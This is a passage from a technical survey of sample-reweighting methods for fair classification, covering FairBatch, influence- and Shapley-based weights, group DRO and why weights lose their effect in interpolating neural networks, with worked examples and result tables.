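Roh and colleagues prove that each update moves $\lambda$ one step closer to its best value, the one with the smallest gap, and that $\lambda$ then stays within one step of it. The smallest gap need not be zero. The proof covers a single gap and assumes that the model has fully adapted to the current $\lambda$ before each update. It also requires a mathematical condition that holds for most convex losses, such as the one in logistic regression. The proof does not cover deep neural networks, or equalised odds and demographic parity, for which FairBatch has two gaps and adjusts only the larger one in each step.

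FairBatch reduced disparities well where its theory applies. On COMPAS, with sex as the sensitive attribute, logistic regression had an equal opportunity gap of 23.9 points without weights, 13.7 with reweighing and 2.2 with FairBatch, which left accuracy unchanged at 68.1%. On Adult, reweighing raised this gap from 5.4 to 13.4 points because its formula targets a different measure, while FairBatch lowered it to 1.1. Improving demographic parity reduced accuracy more. On synthetic data, the demographic parity gap fell from 25.7 to 4.0 points, but accuracy fell from 88.5% to 79.4%.

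### Gaps that close only on the training data

Repeatedly adjusting weights until the training gap vanishes can overfit that gap, just as a model can overfit labels. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing*, argue that cell weights leave many people close to the decision boundary, so a small difference between training and test data moves some of them across it and reopens the gap.

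Their method has two parts. The first adapts the reweighing formula by comparing expected and observed *predictions* instead of labels. In round 2 of the worked example, the classifier predicts positive for 45 people in group A and 30 in group B. If predictions were independent of group, there would be 37.5 in each. The method therefore multiplies the weight of group A's positives by 37.5/45 = 0.83 and that of group B's by 37.5/30 = 1.25, and adjusts the negatives' weights in the same way. A constant in the formula softens these changes. When predictions no longer depend on group, the factors become 1 and the weights stop changing.

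The second part divides each cell's weight among its records in proportion to $e^{-\beta\,|s_i-0.5|}$, where $s_i$ is the record's score and a larger $\beta$ shifts more of the weight to records near the boundary. With $\beta = 1.2$, a record with a score of 0.55 gets 1.6 times the weight of one in the same cell with a score of 0.95. This changes the mix of features inside each cell, so the weights no longer correspond to one threshold per group.

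On Adult, Hu and colleagues compared equal opportunity gaps on training and test data:

| Method | Training gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no weights | 9.32 points | 9.13 points |
| Jiang and Nachum | 0.01 points | 1.19 points |
| Roh and colleagues (FairBatch) | 0.37 points | 2.18 points |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.02 points | 0.08 points |

The first two weighting methods clearly did better on the training data than on new data, though they still removed most of the original gap. The advantage of the last method is less certain. Even a test set with a third of the Adult records would contain only about 600 high-income women, and chance alone typically moves the true positive rate of a group that size by about two points. A test gap of 0.08 points is therefore partly luck, and differences of one or two points between methods could disappear on another split of the data.

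Hu and colleagues prove a bound on the weighted loss on new data, but not on the fairness gap. Their method also needs tuning. The best $\beta$ for equal opportunity was about 1.2 on Adult and 0.4 on COMPAS, and values that were too high made both accuracy and fairness worse. On Adult, reweighting for equalised odds reduced the gap from 9.1 to 0.9 points but lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 81.5%.

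A simpler precaution is to measure the gap on records the model has not trained on, an option Jiang and Nachum mention for their own loop. But this leaves fewer records for training, and the smallest cell may already have too few.

### Searching with a genetic algorithm

All the update rules above require the developer to know which way to move each weight. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* uses a genetic algorithm, which requires only a score for each set of weights. The algorithm starts with 20 random sets, each with one weight between 0 and 2 for every cell. It keeps the sets with the best combinations of predictive performance and fairness, mixes pairs of them, adds random changes and repeats this for 50 generations. The developer can then choose from a range of models with different trade-offs between performance and fairness.

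The experiments used random forests on eleven datasets, two of them from a hospital's screening for depression around childbirth. They compared evolved weights with reweighing and equal weights, using 1,000 models per method in each of 20 repetitions. For reweighing and equal weights, the 1,000 models differed only in their random seeds. For each method, the study kept the models that no other model from that method beat on both performance and fairness, then measured the area these models covered on a plot of the two. A larger area means better or more varied compromises.

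| Performance measure | Fairness measure | Datasets where evolved weights significantly beat both alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Demographic parity | 10 of 11 |
| Area under the ROC curve | Demographic parity | 7 of 11 |
| Area under the ROC curve | False negative rates | 5 of 11 |
| Accuracy | False negative rates | 2 of 11 |

Across all datasets, reweighing did not differ significantly from equal weights on either fairness measure.

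This is good evidence that a single formula misses better compromises, but the study's design favours the evolved weights. A thousand different sets of weights cover more of the plot than a thousand forests trained with the same weights. The study also picked the best models by their test scores, which gives the more varied set a further advantage. It did not compare the evolved weights with random ones, so it is unclear how much the evolutionary search itself contributed.

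According to the study, the gains were larger for demographic parity because that measure is easy to meet by taking positive predictions away. Its example has six people, two in group A and four in group B. Before weighting, nobody in group A and three people in group B get a positive prediction, a gap of 75 points. Afterwards, only one person in group B does, so the gap falls to 25 points even though nobody is better off. Of the two positive predictions removed, one was correct and the other was wrong, so accuracy stays at 67%.

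This can't be the whole explanation, because a classifier that predicts negative for everyone also has equal false negative rates. The scale of the measures probably contributes. The study multiplies each group's deviation in the false negative rate by the share of the population who are positive members of that group. If that share is 10%, a 30-point deviation counts as only 0.03, while a 30-point demographic parity gap counts as 0.30. The false negative measure therefore had much less room to improve.

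### Constraints on weights and constraints on predictions

The loops above measure what the classifier predicts. A method can also require the weights themselves to be balanced, which is easier to enforce but guarantees less. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* and call their constraint a "surrogate" for fairness.

They build on AdaBoost, which trains a series of very simple classifiers and gives more weight in each round to the records that the series has got wrong so far. Their version takes AdaBoost's weights and moves them to the closest set of weights that meets a balance condition. For equal opportunity, the total weight on positives may differ between the groups by at most $\epsilon$. The next simple classifier trains on the balanced weights, but its vote in the final decision depends on its errors under AdaBoost's original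 weights. This keeps part of AdaBoost's theory intact. The average loss after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\exp\Big(-2\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\gamma_t-\delta_t)^2\Big),$$

where $\gamma_t$ is how much better than guessing the simple classifier does on the balanced weights, and $\delta_t$ measures how far the balancing moved the weights. The second number is the cost of fairness in this bound.

The COMPAS results with race as the sensitive attribute illustrate why balanced weights are not enough. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, AdaBoost's own weights already met the balance condition in every round, so the method changed nothing, and the gap in true positive rates was still 18.8 points. Tightening $\epsilon$ to 0.10 lowered the gap only to 16.9 points, a change well within the variation between runs.

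On Adult, the same tightening worked much better, with a gap of 2.9 points compared with 18.5 for AdaBoost. But accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.4%, and training stopped after about five rounds because the new simple classifiers were no longer better than guessing under AdaBoost's weights. The AdaBoost run used for comparison completed all 100 rounds, so stopping early may explain some of the smaller gap.

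The bound on the loss requires $\gamma_t$ to exceed $\delta_t$ in every round. In the run on Adult that Asiaee and Aryan examined in detail, $\gamma_t$ averaged 0.133 and $\delta_t$ averaged 0.326, so the bound does not apply to that run, although the loss still fell.

The comparison with the method of Agarwal and colleagues also needs care. That method had a gap of exactly zero on the Adult and German credit datasets, with accuracies of 76.1% and 70.0% that did not vary between runs. These accuracies match the shares of the more common label in the two datasets, so the classifier almost certainly gave everyone the same prediction. A constraint on predictions does guarantee a small gap, but a classifier with no predictive value can satisfy it.

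### The cost of repeated training

Repeated training takes a lot of computation, and the methods differ greatly in how much training they need. On the synthetic data, Roh and colleagues' method needed 450 epochs for demographic parity, compared with 16,000 for Jiang and Nachum's loop, which retrains the model from the start in every round. The genetic algorithm tests each of its 1,000 sets of weights with ten-fold cross-validation, so one search trains 10,000 forests. This is feasible for a few thousand records but not for a large neural network.

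*FIFA* (2022), a study of fair training on imbalanced data, points out that the randomised classifier of Agarwal and colleagues has to store all the intermediate models to make predictions. For large models, *FIFA* recommends the grid search, which keeps only one model.

Learning a separate weight for every record is harder still. Improving the weights by gradient descent requires knowing how the trained model would change with each of them, which for a neural network means inverting a huge matrix or approximating the result. Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* by giving each record a probability of being kept. They train on a random selection of records, measure fairness, and shift the probabilities towards selections that gave good results. They aim for predictive parity for negative predictions as well as positive ones.

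Zhao and colleagues argue that searching over sample weights also reduces overfitting. A large network can satisfy a fairness penalty on its training data while still relying on the features that cause the unfairness. Searching over sample weights allows less freedom because there are fewer values to adjust. In one of their examples, the dataset has 200,000 images and the network has 11.4 million parameters. But 200,000 weights still leave far more room for overfitting than the four cell weights of the earlier methods.

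## Weights for individual examples, from influence and Shapley values

A developer can also estimate how much each record contributes to a disparity and set its weight accordingly, without retraining the model for every candidate set of weights. The influence function, from robust statistics, estimates how a fitted model would change if one record counted slightly more or less. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides credit for a model's performance on some measure among its training records.

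### Why records in one cell can need different weights

Cell weighting gives the same weight to all records with the same group and label, although those records can have opposite effects on a gap. Suppose a lender's model uses only a person's district. Each district has 100 people, and each person's score is the share of positives in their district.

| District | Group A positives | Group B positives | Negatives, both groups | Score |
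|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 30 | 60 | 0.4 |
| South | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0.6 |

The average score is 0.56 for group A's positives and 0.48 for group B's, a smoothed equal opportunity gap of 8 points. Removing one of group B's negatives from the north raises the northern score to 40/99, or 0.404. Most of group B's positives live there, so the gap narrows by 0.16 points. Removing one from the south instead widens the gap by 0.24 points, because the higher southern score mainly benefits group A. Both records are in the same cell, so a cell weight would change their influence together.

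Li and Liu (2022), in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, give another reason for individual weights. They suspect that biased labelling gave some records in a cell the wrong label, and argue that an ideal method would reduce the weights of those records and leave the other weights unchanged.

Individual weights help less when the labels are reliable and an unrestricted model takes the group as an input. In that case, four well-chosen cell weights already lead to the best fair classifier for the measures that Zeng and colleagues' theorem covers.

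### The influence function

Training without a penalty ends at parameters $\hat\theta$ where the gradients of all records sum to zero. Now change the weight of record $k$ by a small amount $\epsilon$. The new parameters, $\hat\theta+\Delta$, must satisfy

$$\sum_i \nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta+\Delta) + \epsilon\,\nabla\ell_k(\hat\theta+\Delta) = 0.$$

For a small shift, the sum on the left is approximately its old value plus $H\Delta$, where $H=\sum_i\nabla^2\ell_i(\hat\theta)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The old value is zero. Ignoring the tiny product of $\epsilon$ and $\Delta$ leaves $H\Delta + \epsilon\nabla\ell_k(\hat\theta) = 0$, so

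$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_k(\hat\theta).$$

Any smooth quantity $f$ that depends on the parameters then changes by about $\nabla f^\top\Delta$. If $f$ is the total loss of group $a$, removing record $k$ (so that $\epsilon=-1$) changes it by about

$$I_a(k) = \sum_{j\in a}\nabla\ell_j^\top\, H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_k.$$

The larger the Hessian, the less the parameters change when a record is removed. In the example, each district has its own log-odds, and the Hessian for the north is 100 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 24. A negative record from the north has a gradient of 0.4, so removing it should raise the northern log-odds by 0.4/24 = 0.0167. The exact change is 0.0168. If only ten people lived in the north, the Hessian would be 2.4 and the predicted change would be ten times as large.

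The formula requires a strictly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so that the Hessian has an inverse and retraining leads back to the one minimum. A neural network's loss can be flat in some directions and curve downwards in others, so the Hessian may have no inverse, and retraining may end at a different minimum from the one the formula describes.

Even with a convex loss, the formula extrapolates linearly, which is inaccurate for large changes. It predicts that closing the 8-point gap requires removing 50 of the 60 northern negatives, but removing 33 would roughly close it. Removing 50 would raise the northern score to 0.8 and turn the gap into 8 points in group B's favour.

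Li and Liu saw a similar pattern on Adult. For 500 random records, influence closely predicted the effect of removing each one and retraining. When they removed 250 records at a time, predictions and actual effects were still highly correlated, but the errors were larger.

### From influence to weights

Li and Liu turn these predictions into weights with a linear programme, which finds the smallest or largest value of a linear sum under linear constraints. Write $d_i = 1-w_i$ for the reduction in record $i$'s weight, $F_i$ for the predicted change in the fairness gap if the record is removed, and $U_i$ for the predicted change in total loss. With a current gap of $G$, the programme is

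$$\text{minimise}\ \sum_i d_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i d_i F_i = -G,\quad \sum_i d_i U_i \le 0,\quad 0\le d_i\le 1.$$

It removes the least weight that brings the predicted gap to zero without raising the predicted loss. If no weights meet both conditions, a fallback programme reduces the gap as far as it can, with a cap on the total weight removed. The developer then retrains the model once.

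The method measures the gap and the loss on a validation set, so only the validation records need group labels. *FairIF* (Wang, Wu and He, 2022), a two-stage method for deep networks, also needs group labels only for validation records. For equal opportunity, $G$ is the difference between the average losses of the two groups' positives. It is a proxy for the difference in true positive rates, which jumps when a person's score crosses the threshold and so has no useful gradient.

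Although the weights can take any value from 0 to 1, most end up at exactly 0 or 1. The linear programme has only two constraints besides the limits on each record, so if it is feasible, it has an optimal solution in which at most two records have a weight strictly between 0 and 1. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver (2023), in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting*, found that every weight in their tests of the method was 0 or 1, so in practice the method drops some records and keeps the rest.

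Li and Liu add two settings, tuned on the validation set, to correct for errors in the predictions. One lowers the predicted fairness improvement that the programme must reach, and the other requires a predicted gain in utility as a safety margin. For logistic regression on Adult, they required half of the predicted reduction in the equal opportunity gap and a fifth for demographic parity.

### What "no utility cost" means

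The claim in the paper's title rests on a theorem about small changes. If the gradients of the gap and the validation loss do not lie on the same line, some direction in parameter space reduces the gap without raising the loss. When the training records' gradients span all directions, some set of weights produces a step in that direction.

The theorem does not give the size of the improvement possible without raising validation loss, which can move differently from accuracy on new people. On the training records, the gradient of the total loss is zero, so every sufficiently small reweighting leaves that loss unchanged to a first approximation, and the loss rises noticeably only as the step grows. If the training and validation records come from the same population, much of the predicted reduction in validation loss may reflect chance differences between the two samples. A real improvement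 is more plausible when the validation labels are better than the training labels.

Li and Liu tested logistic regression on four datasets and small neural networks on two of them. In most comparisons, the gap between groups shrank and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, but in a few, accuracy fell slightly. They accept that demographic parity must reduce accuracy when base rates differ. In a test by Yang and colleagues on Adult, the method lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 80.7% when it targeted demographic parity, but left it at 82.6% when it targeted false positive rates. The method therefore does not always preserve accuracy, and a developer has to check its effect on separate test data.

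### IFFair

Yang and colleagues apply the same formula to the total loss of each group. If $I_B(k)$ is negative, removing record $k$ should reduce the loss of the disadvantaged group B. Their method, IFFair, has two versions:

- **IFFair-Uniform** selects the records whose removal should reduce group B's loss and raise group A's. They all get one common weight between 0 and 1. The method chooses this weight to minimise the sum of several fairness gaps, each relative to its original size, while keeping the loss of utility within a set tolerance.
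- **IFFair-Diverse** selects the records for which $I_B(k)-I_A(k)$ is negative and gives each its own weight. It uses a linear programme much like that of Li and Liu, with one setting for fairness and one for utility.

Both versions end by retraining the model. Yang and colleagues intend the diverse version to capture finer differences between records, but its programme also has only two main constraints, so it will also tend to keep or drop whole records.

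The two selection rules select the same records when an unpenalised model is fully fitted and the developer measures influence on its training records. The gradients of groups A and B then sum to zero, so $I_A(k) = -I_B(k)$ for every record, and every predicted gain for group B is an equal predicted loss for group A. This equality no longer holds if the model is trained with a penalty or the developer measures influence on a separate dataset.

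Yang and colleagues tested IFFair on seven datasets and four measures: demographic parity, false positive rates, equalised odds and overall error. With logistic regression, the uniform version cut the gap by more than half in 17 of the 28 cases, and the diverse version in 19. They report no case where the gap was larger than in the unweighted model. Each result is a single figure with no range across repeated runs, so small differences are uncertain, especially on German credit, which has 1,000 records.

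For a small neural network, they computed influence only for the last layer, where the loss is convex. This ignores how a record shapes the earlier layers. The diverse version still reduced every gap, but by more than half in only 10 of 28 cases. Simple cell weights, inversely proportional to the size of each cell, left a smaller gap than IFFair in 11 of the 28, but usually at a higher cost in accuracy. The table gives three of the datasets, including MEPS, a survey of medical spending:

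| Dataset | Weights | Demographic parity gap | Average equalised odds gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 19.3 points | 20.2 points | 84.2% |
| Adult | Cell weights | 20.2 points | 10.9 points | 80.3% |
| Adult | IFFair-Diverse | 17.3 points | 14.2 points | 84.1% |
| COMPAS | None | 16.0 points | 28.2 points | 62.0% |
| COMPAS | Cell weights | 3.7 points | 7.6 points | 59.2% |
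| COMPAS | IFFair-Diverse | 8.4 points | 11.8 points | 61.7% |
| MEPS | None | 11.6 points | 20.3 points | 85.2% |
| MEPS | Cell weights | 8.7 points | 9.8 points | 78.5% |
| MEPS | IFFair-Diverse | 7.1 points | 6.7 points | 85.2% |

Part of the difference in accuracy comes from the design of the comparison, because IFFair explicitly limits the loss of utility and these cell weights have no setting to soften the correction. Like FairBalance, the cell weights give positives and negatives equal total weight in each group.

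Yang and colleagues say the fairness measures improved without conflicting with one another. The impossibility results allow this when improvements are partial, and some of the gaps remained large. In the Communities and Crime data, for example, the neural network's demographic parity gap fell only from 43.2 to 38.2 points. The measures also overlap, since the false positive gap makes up half of the equalised odds average. The experiments do not test what happens when a developer reduces one gap to nearly zero on data with very different base rates.

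### FairShap

The Shapley value of record $i$ is the average change in a performance score when that record joins the training data, taken over all possible orders of adding the records one at a time. The values of all records add up to the total change in the score, and a record that never changes the score has a value of zero.

For example, suppose a classifier predicts the label of the nearest training record, and the score is 1 if it correctly predicts one positive person and 0 otherwise. With no training data, the score is 0. There are three training records:

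| Training record, by distance | Label | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | Positive | 5/6 |
| Second | Negative | −1/6 |
| Farthest | Positive | 1/3 |

The nearest record makes the prediction correct in five of the six possible orders. The negative record makes it wrong in one order, when it is added after the farthest record but before the nearest. The farthest record makes it correct in the two orders where it comes first.

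Calculating Shapley values directly means training the model on every subset of the data. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver avoid this in FairShap by using a nearest-neighbour classifier, for which an exact shortcut exists. For each person in a reference set, the method sorts the training records by distance and computes each record's value in turn, starting with the farthest. Averaging a record's values over the group A positives in the reference set gives its contribution to group A's true positive rate. Averaging over the group B positives gives its contribution to group B's rate, and the difference between the two contributions is the record's share of the equal opportunity gap.

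Records that help the disadvantaged group more than the other get larger weights. FairShap rescales the values so that the lowest weight is 0 and the average is 1. After this step, a record with a Shapley value of zero usually has a positive weight, so the properties that justify Shapley values no longer hold for the weights themselves. There is also no guarantee that training another type of model with these weights will close its gap. (Despite the similar name, the method that Zhu, Bian and You (2026), in *FairSHAP*, propose changes feature values instead of weights.)

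Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver compared the methods using gradient boosting and 50 random splits of each dataset. The FairShap rows below use the weights for equal opportunity:

| Dataset and attribute | Weights | Equal opportunity gap | Average odds difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | None | 45.1 points | 27.8 points | 80.3% |
| Adult, sex | Reweighing | 0.2 points | 0.1 points | 79.0% |
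| Adult, sex | Li and Liu | 15.9 points | 9.2 points | 78.7% |
| Adult, sex | FairShap | 0.2 points | Under 0.1 points | 79.0% |
| COMPAS, race | None | 18.4 points | 21.8 points | 66.3% |
| COMPAS, race | Reweighing | 2.8 points | 0.7 points | 64.9% |
| COMPAS, race | Li and Liu | 16.5 points | 19.8 points | 66.0% |
| COMPAS, race | FairShap | 2.7 points | 0.4 points | 65.0% |
| German credit, sex | None | 10.7 points | 18.5 points | 69.7% |
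| German credit, sex | Reweighing | 6.2 points | 12.3 points | 69.5% |
| German credit, sex | Li and Liu | 10.7 points | 18.5 points | 69.7% |
| German credit, sex | FairShap | 2.9 points | 4.9 points | 68.3% |

On Adult and COMPAS, FairShap did almost exactly as well as using one weight for each of four cells. One likely reason is that many people in the same cell of the Adult data had identical features, so individual weights could add little. The only features were age band, years of education, sex and race, which allow about 250 combinations for 34,189 training records.

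FairShap did better than reweighing on German credit, but 70% of the people in that dataset have good credit, so predicting good credit for everyone would be more accurate than any of the models in the table. The influence weights may have done poorly partly because the study reused the settings that Li and Liu had tuned for other models.

The reference set can also come from outside the training data, so a small balanced dataset can guide training on a large skewed one. In a test of classifying sex from photographs, the training set had 7,439 men and 2,086 women, and FairShap used a more balanced set of faces as its reference. Accuracy rose from 77.2% to 79.9%. The share of women classified correctly rose from 63.5% to 78.2%, while the share of men fell from 89.6% to 81.3%. The test faces came from the same balanced source as the reference set. The study did not compare FairShap with simply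 giving women and men equal total weight, so it is unclear how much the individual values contributed.

### Cost, stability and auditing

Computing cell weights takes a single pass through the data. FairShap took about 13 seconds on Adult, where it valued 34,189 training records for each of 7,326 reference people. Influence weights are slower because they require computing and inverting the Hessian. Computing it takes time proportional to the number of records times the square of the number of parameters, and inverting it takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver estimate that each run takes about 100 seconds for 60,000 records, so trying 20 settings with ten-fold cross-validation would take about 20,000 seconds. Approximations can reduce this time for larger models.

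Individual weights also depend on choices that don't affect cell weights. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A Case for Data Valuation Transparency via DValCards*, tried different ways of filling in missing entries in nine datasets and found that the ranking of records by value changed substantially. In one example, two ways of handling missing data produced rankings with a correlation of 0.32 (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical order). Values based on accuracy were sometimes lower for under-represented groups, so a developer who drops low-value records may remove more of those groups' data.

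The nearest-neighbour Shapley values that FairShap uses are also sensitive to the reference set. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to the features of validation records and found that the training records' values shrank towards zero, because the noise changed which records were nearest. FairShap's rescaling would cancel a uniform shrinkage, but not a change in the records' ranking. A larger reference set makes the results more stable. In Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver's tests, average results were similar for all sizes, but individual results varied less between runs as the set grew.

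Cell weights change only when the counts change. In the 200-person population from the background section, correcting one label in group B from negative to positive would lower the weight of that group's positives from 1.75 to 1.69. The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) warns that reweighting in general can make classifiers less stable and the process less transparent, but both problems are easier to check with four cell weights than with thousands of individual weights.

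An auditor can recompute four cell weights from a table of counts. To reproduce individual weights, the auditor would need the training records, the reference set and every preprocessing step. Weights based on influence would also require the fitted model and solver settings. Naggita and LaChance propose a standard document that records these choices and reports results before and after the developer applies the values.

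Individual values can still help an auditor find records worth checking, such as possible labelling errors. But a large effect on a gap does not show that a label is wrong. In the district example, removing northern negatives narrows the gap even if all of those people did fail to repay.

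## Why weights can lose their effect in large neural networks

The methods described so far rely on a model that cannot classify every training record correctly, so the weights influence which errors it makes. A large neural network often makes no training errors. If training then continues long enough, the developer's choice of weights can have almost no effect on the final classifier.

### Weights on losses that are almost zero

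In the 200-person population, people with the same features had different labels. No model could be right about all of them, so the weights determined who got a positive prediction. But in datasets of photographs or long texts, almost every record is unique, so a network with enough parameters can learn each label, including wrong ones. Researchers call such a network overparameterised, and say that it interpolates the data once it fits every record.

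An interpolating network gives its training records scores close to 0 or 1. A positive record with a score of 0.9999 has a loss of 0.0001, and a weight of 8 raises that to 0.0008, which barely changes the gradient. The link between weights and thresholds also no longer holds, because shifting a threshold changes no predictions when every score is close to 0 or 1.

If the loss could reach exactly zero on every record, the weighted total would be zero for any weights. Cross-entropy only approaches zero, so the outcome depends on which solution gradient descent approaches. Soudry and colleagues studied linear models on separable data, where a straight boundary can separate all positives from all negatives. They showed that the model approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest records on both sides.

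That boundary does not depend on the weights. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains why for whole-number weights. Giving a record a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times. The copies all lie in the same place, so the records nearest the boundary stay the same and the boundary does not move. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves the result for all positive weights and extends it to some nonlinear networks.

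### An example with two records

Suppose a model has one feature $x$, with a negative record at $x=-1$ and a positive record at $x=1$. The log-odds are $kx+b$, so the boundary is at $-b/k$. The positive record has a weight of 8. When the slope $k$ is large, the weighted loss is approximately

$$8e^{-(k+b)} + e^{-(k-b)}.$$

For a given slope, the best intercept $b$ makes the two terms equal, so $b=\frac12\log 8\approx 1.04$. The table gives exact values:

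| Slope | Best intercept | Boundary | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | −0.60 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1.05 | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.04 | −0.10 | 0.0003 |
| 20 | 1.04 | −0.05 | 0.00000001 |

The weight still adds a nearly constant amount to the log-odds. But a steeper slope always lowers the loss, so the slope keeps growing and the boundary moves back to the midpoint, where it would be without weights. A new person at $x=-0.3$ gets a positive prediction when the slope is 2 and a negative one when it is 5.

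The effect of the sample weights fades slowly because the gradient shrinks in proportion to $e^{-k}$ as the slope $k$ grows. Going from a slope of 5 to a slope of 10 takes roughly 150 times as many steps as reaching 5 did, so a network trained only briefly may still respond strongly to the sample weights.

### Experiments with cats and dogs

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether real networks behave this way. They trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs. They varied the ratio of the weights on the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256, trained for 1,000 epochs, and tracked the share of test images that the network classified as dogs.

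The training weights had a large effect early in training, but by the end they were not clearly related to the share of images classified as dogs. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks with the same training weights but different random starting points. The 82% is slightly inflated because each of the 17 predictions was a majority vote over nine networks. Mislabelling 5% of the training images on purpose did not restore the effect, since the network could memorise the wrong labels too.

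L2 regularisation and batch normalisation both preserved some of the training weights' effect. L2 regularisation penalises squared parameters, which discourages the large parameters that make the effect fade. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, has no such penalty and did not help. Batch normalisation rescales signals inside the network, but Byrd and Lipton could not establish why it helped.

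These experiments weighted classes and did not involve groups of people. The argument holds for any positive weights, including cell weights.

### Worst-group accuracy and equal rates

Most later studies measure worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group. Each "group" is a combination of a label and an attribute, called a cell in this report. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the label is whether the person has blond hair and the attribute is sex, so there are four cells.

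Accuracy among blond men is the true positive rate for men, and accuracy among men who are not blond is one minus the false positive rate for men. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the lowest of the rates compared under equalised odds, and raising it does not necessarily make those rates equal. If the true positive rates of two groups rise from 60% and 70% to 65% and 90%, the lower rate improves by 5 points, but the gap grows from 10 points to 25.

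A high minimum accuracy limits some gaps. If every cell has an accuracy of at least 88%, neither the true positive gap nor the false positive gap can exceed 12 points. It does not limit the demographic parity gap, which for a perfect classifier equals the difference in base rates, or 22 points in the CelebA training data. A classifier that never predicts blond has no gap on any of these measures, but its worst-group accuracy is zero. A developer who needs equal rates therefore has to measure them separately from worst-group accuracy. Ionescu and colleagues similarly recommend examining each group's error rates as well as parity measures.

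### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever cell currently has the highest loss. It gives each cell a total weight $q_g$ and updates it during training by

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}},$$

where $L_g$ is the cell's average loss and $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose two cells start with equal weight and have losses of 0.9 and 0.3. With a step size of 0.1, ten updates at those losses give them weights of 0.65 and 0.35. If the losses were 0.0009 and 0.0003 instead, ten updates would leave both weights at almost exactly 0.5.

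Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested the method in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They used CelebA and two other datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the label, a pattern known as a spurious correlation. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" often accompany contradictions. The image models were ResNet-50 networks, and the text model was BERT, a language model from 2018. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data:

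| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | Ordinary | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Standard, to convergence | Group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Ordinary | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Strong L2 penalty | Group DRO | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | Ordinary | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

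With standard training, both methods fitted at least 99% of the training records in every cell, and group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds it gained 17 points, although Sagawa and colleagues say the two methods performed similarly. Weighting can therefore still have some effect when a model interpolates the training data.

A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the model from fitting every record, so it must again make some errors. Ordinary training puts many of them in the smallest cells, which contribute little to the average loss, while group DRO keeps errors from concentrating there. Neither a penalty nor early stopping is enough alone, as the low figures for ordinary training show.

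Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with fixed weights that count every cell equally, and tuned the penalty and stopping time for both. Fixed weights reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, fixed weights reached 64.8%, below the 66.4% from ordinary training. Group DRO slightly lowered average accuracy, from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA.

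### Why changing the weights during training may not help

Group DRO changes its weights during training, so the results for fixed weights do not directly cover it. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) address this case in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, where ERM (empirical risk minimisation) means ordinary training. Their analysis covers any method that trains on a weighted average of losses, even if the weights change at every step.

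The argument is simplest for linear regression with squared loss. Suppose there is one record with features (1, 2) and a target of 5, and both parameters start at zero. Many pairs of parameters fit this record, such as (5, 0) and (3, 1). But every gradient step adds a multiple of (1, 2), so the only fit that training can reach is (1, 2). Weighting the record changes the length of the steps but not their direction, so it doesn't change which fit training can reach.

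With more records, each step is a combination of their feature vectors. If these vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, training can reach only one point that fits all the records. The weights affect the route to that point. Zhai and colleagues prove that training reaches it if the weights settle at positive values and the steps are small enough. In their example with six images of handwritten digits (five zeros and a one), ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all ended with the same parameters.

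The result extends to very wide neural networks, where the difference between weighted and ordinary training shrinks as the width grows. A small L2 penalty does not change this conclusion. If the final training loss is below $\epsilon$, the predictions of the weighted and unweighted models differ by at most order $\sqrt\epsilon$, so the penalty has to be strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit before the sample weights can have much effect.

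The theorems assume that training continues indefinitely and that the network is wide enough to behave almost like a linear model. Practical networks may not behave this way, which could explain the improvement on Waterbirds. The results for classification with the logistic loss cover linear models and wide networks with a penalty.

### How model size changes what a network memorises

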